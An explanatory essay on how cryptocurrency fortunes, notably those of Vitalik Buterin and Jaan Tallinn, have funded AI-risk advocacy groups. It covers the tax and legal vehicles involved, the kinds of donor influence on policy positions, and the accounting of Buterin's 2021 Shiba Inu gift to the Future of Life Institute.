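# Cryptocurrency Wealth and AI-Risk Advocacy: Who Paid, and Whether the Money Shaped Policy

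## Crypto fortunes, AI-risk groups and the legal forms of giving

AI-risk advocacy is public campaigning, lobbying or policy work meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Several advocacy organisations have received much of their money from people with cryptocurrency fortunes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, is the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that has campaigned and made grants on extreme risks, chiefly from AI, since 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and by 2020 kept most of his wealth in crypto, co-founded FLI and funds a yearly round of grants to groups with similar concerns. Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. People disagree about whether this money changed what the groups ask of governments, and the answer depends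 partly on facts about tax, legal form and scale.

### Why the gifts come in tokens

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded by a network of computers in a shared public ledger, without a bank. The people who start such a network usually hold some of its tokens from the beginning, and early users buy or earn tokens while the price is near zero. Buyers in Ethereum's first public sale, in 2014, paid roughly 30 US cents for each unit of its token, ether. In January 2018 one ether sold for about $1,240, about four thousand times the 2014 price.

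Holders of crypto fortunes must sell their tokens to turn them into cash, and the sale can bring a tax bill. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats tokens as property, so a seller owes tax on the gain. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions* defines the gain as the sale proceeds minus the "basis", which is roughly what the holder originally paid. For most assets held longer than a year, the top federal rate is 20%, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. Kiplinger's *Updated Capital Gains Tax Thresholds for 2026* puts the threshold for that rate at $613,700 of taxable income for a married couple filing jointly, which a crypto founder selling a large holding at a gain would probably exceed.

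Donors who give virtual currency to a charity owe no tax on its gain in value, according to IRS guidance for transactions before 2025. If they have held the currency for more than a year, they can also generally deduct its full market value from their taxable income, and that rule still applies.

If a founder sells tokens that cost her $100,000 for $10 million, her gain is $9.9 million, the tax at 20% is $1.98 million, and $8.02 million remains for the charity. If she donates the tokens instead, the charity receives the full $10 million, about a quarter more, and normally owes no tax when it sells them because it is exempt. Her deduction also rises from $8.02 million to $10 million, although annual limits tied to her income restrict how fast she can use it. State taxes and a separate federal tax on investment income can widen the gap.

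For a deduction above $5,000, the donor needs a qualified appraisal. The charity signs a form to acknowledge receipt, but its signature does not endorse the appraised value, and what it later gets for the tokens may differ from that value. In December 2017 an anonymous bitcoin holder announced the Pineapple Fund, a giveaway of 5,057 coins then worth about $86 million. The fund gave and sold its coins over the next five months, and they brought in about $55 million. The gap between a holding's quoted worth (its book value) and the proceeds of its sale (its realised value) can be far greater for thinly traded tokens than it was for bitcoin.

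Tallinn has described the tax motive himself. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that he had given cryptocurrency for AI safety research to Faculty, a London AI company in which he already held a stake. He gave 350 ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. Tallinn explained that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and that converting it to cash would have meant an unnecessary capital gains tax bill and a smaller gift. Faculty is a British company, not a charity, so the episode illustrates the motive better than it illustrates American charity law. Under US rules, the recipient of an ordinary gift takes over the donor's basis, which postpones the tax until the recipient sells, whereas a charity's exemption removes the tax.

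Faculty also had trouble accounting for the gift. Its accountants had to look for someone who knew how to record cryptocurrency, and they decided to treat it as an intangible asset, so a fall in price would count as a loss but a rise would not appear in the accounts. The company sold about $144,000 of the ether in the year to March 2020 and kept most of the rest. Any organisation that keeps donated tokens has a small financial stake in the crypto market for as long as it holds them.

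### What AI-risk groups do

The groups publish research, commission polls, brief legislators, collect signatures for open letters and, increasingly, hire lobbyists. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how this work became an industry in Washington in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, launched in August 2023, had met two dozen lawmakers by October, and the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Some groups wanted limits on the development of advanced models, and others wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. Crypto money was not prominent among their backers. Most of the groups had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, and the first donor Matsakis named was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.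 One founder was funding his group himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose head had earlier started a crypto company, would say only that its first donors came from technology and finance.

AI-risk groups ask governments for measures ranging from reporting requirements to temporary bans on training. Incident-reporting rules require developers to tell a regulator when a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Liability rules make the developer pay for the harm. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a system above some threshold of capability or computing power. A pause stops such training for a time. FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Licences and pauses both need an authority that can find large computing clusters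 and shut them down, so they are a slightly surprising cause for people who made their fortunes from cryptocurrency, a technology designed to work without central authorities.

### The legal vehicles

American law limits what different kinds of nonprofit may do with a donor's money, which matters to groups that want new legislation. Chung (2025) describes the main categories for Congress in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A charity, or 501(c)(3), may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. The word "substantial" has no exact threshold. A public charity, meaning one with broad support, can choose a numerical test instead, but Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of those eligible have done so.

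Under that test, the lobbying allowance starts at 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, and the rate falls to 5% as spending rises. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* puts the ceiling at $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity spending $10 million could spend $650,000 of it on lobbying and would pay a 25% tax on anything above that. Spending on appeals to the public to press their legislators has a separate, lower ceiling of at most $250,000.

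These limits restrict charities less than they seem to, because the definition of lobbying is narrow. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony at a legislature's request, discussion of a broad social issue without reference to specific legislation, and contact with government agencies on matters other than legislation. A rich charity can spend tens of millions of dollars persuading the public that advanced AI is dangerous, as long as it spends no more than about $1 million asking for a particular law. The boundary is unclear, though, because an appeal to the public on a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

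An advocacy group, or 501(c)(4), has no such limit on lobbying. According to the IRS, lobbying may be its only activity, as long as the legislation relates to its purpose. But its donors get no charitable deduction, so a token holder who gives to one loses a large part of the tax advantage. Many organisations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4) for this reason.

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account held by a larger charity, called the sponsor. According to the IRS, the sponsor has legal control of contributions once they are made, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants and investments. In practice, a donor can contribute tokens near the top of the market, claim the deduction at once and choose the recipients years later, because the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Leff (2025), in *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation*, reports that these accounts held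 $326 billion in 2023 and remarks that the funds arguably do nothing themselves.

Super PACs are political committees governed by election law. They may spend without limit for or against candidates and, according to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, may accept unlimited contributions from individuals and corporations. They may not give money to a candidate or coordinate their spending with one.

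| Vehicle | Lobbying | Elections | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | None | No; only the IRS receives them |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) with few donors | 20% tax on any spending | None | Yes |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Allowed, but not as its main activity | No; the group keeps them in its own records |
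| Donor-advised fund | Sponsor follows the rules for public charities | None | No |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending | Yes, but the named donor may be another organisation |

The gap in the table's last cell arises when a token holder gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, because the public filing can name only the 501(c)(4). The Congressional Research Service warned in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* (2016) that the original source of a super PAC's funds is not necessarily disclosed. Anyone tracing crypto money therefore relies heavily on what donors and recipients choose to announce. Unlike bank transfers, token gifts appear on a public ledger, though under an address rather than a name.

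An endowment is a pool of money that a charity invests and draws on over many years. It is not a separate legal form, and the charity reports it among its assets in the annual return it must make public. A group with a large endowment can keep paying its staff after losing its biggest donor's goodwill, unlike a group that depends on yearly grants.

### Crypto money in proportion

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of work on AI risk, and it has no connection to crypto. It gives away mainly the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fullest recent tally of the field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, though many of its figures are best guesses.

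| Origin of the wealth | Main channel | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Moskovitz and Tuna) | Coefficient Giving | $351m to $409m | about $1bn expected |
| AI companies | OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m expected |
| Fortune held largely in crypto (Tallinn) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $34m |
| Crypto (Buterin, largest donor) | FLI's grants to others | $7m | no total yet |
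| Tesla, SpaceX and PayPal (Elon Musk) | One early gift to FLI, $10m in 2015 | none listed | none listed |

The two figures for Coefficient in 2025 come from different counts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training for new people, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund got $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which includes grants outside AI. Those lists also leave out some very large grants, including $160 million in 2026 to a new research organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had published no list of recipients.

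Tallinn's figure for 2026 is firmer because it is his share of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million, so nearly half the money in that round came from a Facebook fortune, even though the fund is the best-known channel for crypto-held money. Tallinn has also promised $10 million to a new grant round, Lightcone Commons, if others match it.

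The 2025 totals in Manifund's bulletin add up to roughly $570 million, with some double counting, and Tallinn's fund accounts for about 6% of that. The fund's giving has been shrinking relative to Coefficient's. In 2024 it gave $41 million, about a quarter of what Coefficient reported for its AI work that year. In 2025 the share was a tenth, and in 2026 Tallinn's part of the main round is about a thirtieth of what Coefficient expects to commit. Other crypto donors have not made up the difference. The foundation of Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the Ripple and Stellar networks, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund notes that the plan seems not to have materialised. Some funders in the bulletin disclose little about where their money came from, so its figures for crypto donors are best read as a minimum.

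Money from AI companies and their staff may soon far exceed all of this. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion in charitable wealth between them. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually across all causes. The projection depends on both companies listing their shares, and nobody knows what fraction would go to AI risk. As TNW points out, the budget for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies. That dependence is at least as awkward as the one on crypto.

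A tally of grants understates crypto money because it omits what FLI spends on its own campaigns. Much of Coefficient's total, meanwhile, pays for laboratories, salaries and computing time for researchers who never lobby legislators. Crypto donors supply a small and falling share of the field's money, but a few percent of the total can still be most of one campaigning group's budget.

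## What it means for a donor to shape a policy position

A donor who pays most of a group's budget can affect its policy positions in several ways, some of which don't involve the group changing its mind. Each leaves different evidence. An email in which the donor tells the group what to ask Congress for would prove that he gave orders, but his money could have had an effect even if no such email exists.

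### Four kinds of influence, and the reverse

Control is influence in which the donor directs what position the organisation takes, whether through a condition in the grant agreement, a seat on the board or a phone call. The clearest examples come from companies. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes an anti-obesity group to which Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million. The company's chief health and science officer had a say in who would lead the group and edited its mission statement, which shifted the blame for obesity towards lack of exercise.

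In selection, the donor funds organisations that already hold the position. No organisation changes its views, but those whose views he likes gain money relative to the rest. Funders can also create such organisations. Manifund lists Project Tailwind, a call launched in September 2026 for founders to start new AI safety groups aimed at catastrophic risks. A funder who decides a new group's purpose comes close to control, even if he never contacts the group again.

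Anticipation occurs when an organisation adjusts its position to keep or win funding without being asked. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with "no strings attached", to a national association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". If nobody at the foundation asked for the change, it was either anticipation or a coincidence.

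A donor has influence through capacity when the money helps an organisation promote a position it would have held anyway. The group hires more staff, commissions more polls and meets more legislators, but its demands stay the same. Capacity usually occurs together with selection, the donor's choice of which groups to fund, because the chosen groups then use the money to expand their work.

An organisation can also influence its donor. A programmer might read a group's papers, come to believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and start funding the group. His views would then match the group's as closely as if he had bought its opinion, even though the group had persuaded him before he gave any money.

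| Influence | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Grant terms, board votes or messages in which the donor sets a position | The group opposes the donor's known view and he has no means to stop it |
| Selection | The group published the position before the first gift, and the donor passed over groups with other views | The donor also funds groups that disagree with him, or the group took up the position only after the gift |
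| Anticipation | The group moves towards the donor's view as a renewal approaches, with no new facts to explain it; staff describe avoiding a subject | The group keeps its position after the donor changes his, with a renewal due |
| Capacity | Staff, campaigns and lobbying grow after the gift, and the demands stay the same | Activity does not grow, or the demands change along with it |
| Persuasion of the donor | The donor's stated views move towards the group's after he meets it | The donor held the view before he knew of the group |

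If a donor and a group merely agree, any row of the table could explain it, so disagreements between them are more informative. A commenter in lukeprog's quick takes, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that Open Philanthropy used to recommend grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which almost never rejected one. An outsider could have concluded that the couple deferred to Open Philanthropy's staff, or that the staff had learned what the couple would accept. The commenter added that the relationship later changed and that trust had partly broken down.

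Anticipation is the hardest to detect, because a group can please a donor by dropping a subject. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several US states and cities. In 2009 it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, and in 2010 it abandoned the campaign. Someone searching its publications for a statement against soda taxes might find none and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

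### When the donor changes his mind

Suppose two groups hold identical views. Both want governments to license the most powerful AI models, and both spend $5 million a year. A donor gives the first group an irrevocable $50 million and the second a $5 million grant, renewable each December. For three years, the two groups' reports and testimony are much the same.

Then the donor decides that licensing would concentrate too much power in governments and large companies. He now prefers open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter them. The group with the lump sum can ignore him because it still has at least $35 million, enough for seven more years, but the group with the yearly grant has funding only until December.

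The group could drop its support for licensing. That would be anticipation if it acted on hearing that the donor had changed his mind, and control if he made renewal depend on it. The group could also keep its position and lose the grant, which would leave its integrity intact but force it to shrink or find another donor. If he gives the $5 million to a group that campaigns for open-weight models, legislators will hear more from that side and less from the other, although no group has changed its mind. A donor who gives year by year can therefore shift a public debate even if everyone he funds is honest.

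A lump sum protects a group's independence less than it seems to, because the director may hope for a second gift, or the endowment may consist of tokens that lose most of their value. A yearly grant doesn't prove that a group is subservient either, since some donors tolerate dissent and a group with ten donors who give equal amounts can survive losing one. A group depends more on a donor who provides a larger share of its budget and would be harder to replace.

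A donor who makes an unconditional gift has no legal say over how it is spent. He gives up the power to direct the group afterwards, but he still chose which group to fund. He may end up paying for advocacy he opposes, which is roughly the position Buterin described in 2026 when he distanced himself from FLI's political approach.

### The charge that donors bought these positions

Critics of AI-risk groups rarely separate these kinds of influence. They argue that the groups get their money from a few rich people, that the groups' proposals serve those people's financial interests or ideology, and that groups adapt to whoever funds them. The critics conclude that the donors have bought the groups' positions.

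David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known claim of donor influence in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, put the total at more than $1 billion and called the result a top-down movement. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

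The charge has since spread. By September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort, run through philanthropies, research groups and political committees, to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown.

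Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". A comparison of two countries at one moment cannot support that claim, because they differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else. Sacks needed at least a measure of American opinion before and after the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

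Adelstein's reply is now out of date. Forlini cites a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) links that autumn's alarm to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, so its immediate cause was not a donor's campaign. Years of paid advocacy may have made readers more receptive to his post, though nobody has measured by how much.

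### Whose money it is, and how critics count it

A few rich people supply most of the money. Coefficient's grants make up about 70% of the funding Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025, and they come mainly from one couple. Groups that look separate can also depend on the same fortune. Matsakis found in 2023 that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funding from another think tank, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. A legislator who met staff from both might have thought they were independent sources.

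In April 2026, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, tried to total the whole network's funding in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The summary says donors have "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It also counts more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats, and names FLI among the "front groups" that it says hide donors' intentions.

The headline total is misleading. About 86% of it has not yet been given, and most of that is the fortunes Anthropic's founders have promised to donate after they sell their shares. Coefficient's grants account for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion already spent, and much of Coefficient's work has nothing to do with AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a major force in global public health and animal welfare. According to The Next Web, roughly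 half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 will go to global health charities. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, says that the groups spent the whole $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The sum may not be inflated, since Semafor puts Coefficient's giving to date at $7 billion, but Buzzetti's description of what it paid for is wrong.

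The 99.8% figure is no more reliable. In the summary, it is the Democratic share of the entire network's political giving. In Buzzetti's press release, it is the Democratic share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group. Both could be true only by coincidence. Either way, the figure describes how donors and staff spend on elections and does not show whether any group changed its position on AI. Coefficient has also made two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with both conservative and liberal donors. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but 'Election Safeguards' Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash* puts the two grants at $976,000. That is too little to disprove a partisan tilt, but it shows that not all the money goes to one political side.

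Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* instead criticises the report's backers and its press coverage. It points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. It also criticises the *New York Post* for quoting a pro-industry group in its coverage without saying who funds the group, which is part of a network of industry super PACs. These are fair complaints about disclosure, but as a rebuttal they have the same weakness as the report, because who backs the Bull Moose Project has no bearing on whether its arithmetic is right. The arithmetic is wrong because of the pledges and the global health grants.

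### Interests and ideology

A financial interest is harder to establish than the critics suggest, partly because they disagree about what the donors stand to gain. Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that would burden its rivals. On this view, money from the company's founders and investors should produce demands for strict regulation. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them, so the same ties should produce demands that are too weak. Each argument may fit some groups. But if a donor's interest can explain both strict and lenient proposals, identifying that interest does not explain why a group made the proposal it did.

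For crypto donors the link is weaker still, since the price of ether does not obviously depend on whether governments license AI models. But some hold stakes in AI companies, as Tallinn did in Faculty, and each holding needs to be checked separately.

The donors have an ideology, in the sense that they hold strong views about catastrophic risk. People who give to churches, gun-rights groups and campaigns against factory farming have ideologies too. Strong views explain why a donor chooses certain groups. To show that the donor bought those groups' positions, a critic also has to show that the groups would have taken different positions without the donor.

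### Do groups adapt to their funders?

The best research on this premise concerns large US corporations. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) asked whether companies use charity to please politicians. They collected the tax returns of foundations linked to Fortune 500 and S&P 500 companies. They used lobbying disclosures to identify the issues each company cared about, and committee assignments to identify the members of Congress who dealt with those issues.

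When a representative joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell and later recovered. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as a comparable nonprofit without one. Contributions from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which go directly to candidates, followed similar patterns.

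To estimate how much corporate charity is political, the authors compared how strongly the two kinds of giving respond to a politician's importance. If the number of issues that a company and a representative have in common rises by 10%, PAC contributions rise by about 6.4% and charitable gifts by about 0.4%. Assuming that PAC money is entirely political, the political share of charity is the ratio of the two responses:

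0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

That share of the $18 billion that US corporations gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates per year. The estimate depends on a strong assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that a committee seat makes both kinds of giving more useful to the same degree. If the seat makes PAC money twice as responsive, the political share doubles to 12.6%.

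That study shows that donors can have political reasons for choosing a charity, but not what the charities did in return. *Hall of Mirrors*, by the same four economists and Brad Hackinen, comes closer to showing that. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must publish the text, then accept and consider public comments before finalising it. The paper matches almost a million comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. The sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

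One study found that a company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The study compared each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting similarity of interests cannot explain the result. Such overlap was still rare, rising from about 0.18% of cases to 0.31%. In the most demanding test, the increase was 46%, and gifts made in the year after the comments showed no such link.

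A nonprofit's comment was also closer in wording to its donor's after a recent gift, by 6.1% of a standard deviation on a software measure of text similarity. This shift is small, and the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.5%. A separate test found no link between donations and the tone of comments. The test was meant to check whether grantees used the donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor, and the result makes that unlikely. It also means that the data contain no sign of grantees becoming friendlier or more hostile to a rule in step with the donor.

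The effect on regulators was larger. When a company and its recent grantee had both commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often in that discussion.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings of the 2021 results. In the "comments-for-sale" reading, nonprofits change what they say in return for money, which covers control and anticipation. In the "facilitation" reading, companies find nonprofits that already agree with them on an upcoming rule and pay for their work, which is selection followed by capacity. The researchers cannot rule out facilitation, but they note that companies would have to time and target their gifts very precisely for it to explain all the results. They add that even facilitation can mislead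 a regulator who does not know about the gift, because she will take the nonprofit's comment as independent support.

Their case studies show that donors do sometimes buy a policy position outright. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, while the utility was pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power, it doubled its donations, and the branch filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on support. In St Louis, the coal company Peabody stopped funding another NAACP branch after the branch criticised coal to the federal environmental regulator.

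### From corporations to individual donors

The corporate findings apply only partly to people like Buterin and Tallinn. *Hall of Mirrors* leaves out large gifts by individual executives and direct gifts by companies, because nobody can trace them. Marianne Bertrand told Blei that the foundation grants might be "just the tip of the iceberg". Hidden giving may well be worse than visible giving, but the study does not measure it.

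Some differences suggest that the corporate results overstate the problem for AI-risk groups. A utility's profits depend on a particular rule, and it gains most from an ally that seems to have no reason to help it. An AI-risk group exists to argue for controls on AI, and legislators know that when they meet its staff. Many of the large crypto gifts have also been public from the start. Bertrand and colleagues also found weak evidence that research and policy nonprofits responded less to donations than other nonprofits did.

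A group that depends on one donor should be more likely to anticipate his wishes. Most of the nonprofits in a document leaked from the oil company Mobil's foundation had several other corporate donors and could have survived without Mobil's money. An AI-risk group that gets most of its budget from one person has much more to lose by annoying him. In 2026, such groups openly worried about losing a funder.

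The statistical method does not carry over to crypto donors, because there are only a handful of large ones. It could detect small effects because it used over 120 million observations, one for each pairing of a company and a nonprofit in each year. But it is still useful to compare a group's positions after a gift with its own earlier positions, rather than with an ideal of independence.

### Why the source of funds does not settle the argument

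Even if a critic proved that a donor had bought a group's support for licensing, licensing might still be a good idea. Whether it would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on what the law would do, not on who funded the group. Similarly, Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Warnings also come from outside donor-funded groups. Axios reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Many of them work for AI companies, which gives them other biases, but they do not need a philanthropist's grant.

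In the research on corporate giving, some of the most damaging evidence that utilities buy support comes from ten case studies by the Energy and Policy Institute. Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches, notes that the institute's own money came from charities that support conservation and climate action. Anyone who rejects findings because the funder wanted them would have to reject these too, even though the utilities' grants appear in tax records that anyone can check.

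Funding matters when readers have to take a group's word for a claim they cannot check. Suppose a group warns about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Its warning should then triple a reader's odds that a model is dangerous, because 90/30 = 3. If the group wants to please an alarmed donor and so warns about 60% of safe models instead of 30%, its warning should raise those odds by only half, because 90/60 = 1.5. The warning is then weaker evidence, but it is still evidence that the model is dangerous.

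Agreement among ten groups also means less if one donor chose all ten for their views, even if every group is sincere. Disclosing the funding lets a legislator take this into account.

### The crypto-ideology hypothesis

A more specific version of the charge is that crypto wealth pushes AI-risk groups away from licensing and towards open-weight models and decentralised development. A donor who became rich in crypto's open-source, decentralist culture might be expected to have those preferences. If the charge is right, groups with crypto money should be less keen on licences and pauses, and more protective of open-weight models, than groups with other donors that are equally worried about AI risk.

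Each kind of influence would produce a different pattern. Under control or anticipation, a group that once favoured licensing would soften its position after a crypto donor arrived. Under selection, crypto donors would give mainly to groups that were already decentralist. If the money only adds capacity, its origin should make no difference to what a group demands.

The early evidence is mixed at best. FLI took Buterin's money but called for a pause in 2023, nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Daniel Colson, the former crypto founder who heads the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, told Matsakis that his main concern was the development of superintelligence, which he thought could destabilise the world if not managed carefully. Buterin's own views fit the hypothesis much better than FLI's do. He advocates what he calls d/acc, which means speeding up defensive and decentralising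 technologies in preference to central control. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, reports that the Foresight Institute has run centres in San Francisco and Berlin since April 2026 for people working on d/acc, security and decentralised AI. Such work therefore has funding, but we can't tell from this whether crypto wealth is the reason.

A donor's influence is easier to test by comparing one group's positions before and after a large gift than by comparing groups that have crypto money with groups that have Facebook money. Few groups have only one or the other, and even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 combined Tallinn's money with Moskovitz's. FLI had been publishing its views for seven years when Buterin donated tokens in 2021, so its earlier positions can be compared with its later ones.

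## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute

The tokens Buterin gave to FLI were Shiba Inu, a "meme coin", which is a token issued and traded largely as a joke. He had neither bought them nor asked for them. Shiba Inu's pseudonymous makers launched it on the Ethereum network in August 2020 with a supply of one quadrillion tokens and sent about half of them to Buterin. Anyone can send tokens to an Ethereum address they know without the owner's permission, and his address was public. The makers of other meme coins, such as Akita Inu, did the same. They all did it for publicity, because they could advertise that Ethereum's co-founder held their token, and they assumed he would never sell.

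Meme coins soared in the spring of 2021, and at the peak the coins Buterin had been sent unsolicited had a quoted value of about $13 billion. Several effective altruists urged him online to sell them and give the money away, though they were unsure afterwards whether they had influenced him. In mid-May he began selling some of the tokens for ether and donating the proceeds. He gave 13,292 ether, then worth more than $50 million, to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. He also gave 1,050 ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, and 500 to the Charter Cities Institute.

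Buterin gave away or destroyed most of his Shiba Inu tokens rather than trying to sell them. He sent tokens with a quoted value of about $1 billion to CryptoRelief, a fund that the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started in April 2021 to help India through its second wave of Covid-19. FLI received roughly the same amount. He destroyed about 410 trillion more by sending them to an address that nobody can access.

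Buterin has since said he expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for its tokens. By his later estimate, it got about $500 million, at least twenty times as much. If he remembers correctly, he chose to fund FLI but did not mean to make it one of the richest organisations in its field. He had some reason to play down his intentions once he disagreed with FLI's politics, but his low estimate was reasonable for a token like this.

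### Book value and realised value in a thin market

A token's quoted price is the price of the latest trade, which may have been for a few hundred dollars. A book value based on that price does not measure how much buyers are ready to spend on trillions of tokens.

The difference is easy to calculate for the automated exchanges on which many meme coins trade. Such an exchange holds a pool of two assets, say ether and the meme coin, and sets the price so that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. Let E be the value of the ether in the pool, T the number of meme coins in it and S the number that someone sells. Ignoring fees and any change in the price of ether, the seller receives:

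E × S / (T + S)

Suppose the pool holds $50 million of ether and 5 trillion tokens, so each token is priced at $0.00001. At that price, a charity's 50 trillion tokens are worth $500 million on paper. If the charity sells them all at once, it receives $50 million × 50/55, or about $45 million, and the price falls by more than 99%. The charity can never get more than the $50 million of ether in the pool, however many tokens it sells.

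A patient seller can do better, because new buyers bring in more money between sales, and large exchanges may have many more buyers than one pool. But the price can collapse while the seller waits, especially if other holders know that a large sale is coming.

CryptoRelief's experience was closer than FLI's to what Buterin had expected. By mid-October 2021 the fund had collected $429.6 million from all its donors, in ten cryptocurrencies. Even if all of it came from Buterin's tokens, that was less than half of their quoted value. The fund had spent only $36.3 million by then.

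### What FLI's accounts show for 2021

FLI was tiny before the gift. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles the institute's tax returns, FLI received $481,825 in contributions in 2020, paid no salaries, and ended the year with $2.4 million in assets and no debts. It already relied on a large donor, since Open Philanthropy lists a 2020 grant of $176,000, equal to more than a third of that year's contributions. FLI raised about $13.5 million in its first seven years, then received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, roughly fifty times as much.

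That figure is mostly a book value. A charity records donated tokens at their market price when they arrive, and any shortfall appears later as a loss on the sale. The returns give the following revenue for 2021, where the second item is investment income and the third is the loss on assets sold:

$670.5m + $2.6m − $123.6m = $549.5m

Adding the year's revenue to the $2.4 million FLI started with, and subtracting the $16.1 million it spent, gives $535.8 million. FLI reported net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $537.1 million. The difference of a little over $1 million is probably a gain on assets it had not yet sold, which would not count as revenue on the tax return.

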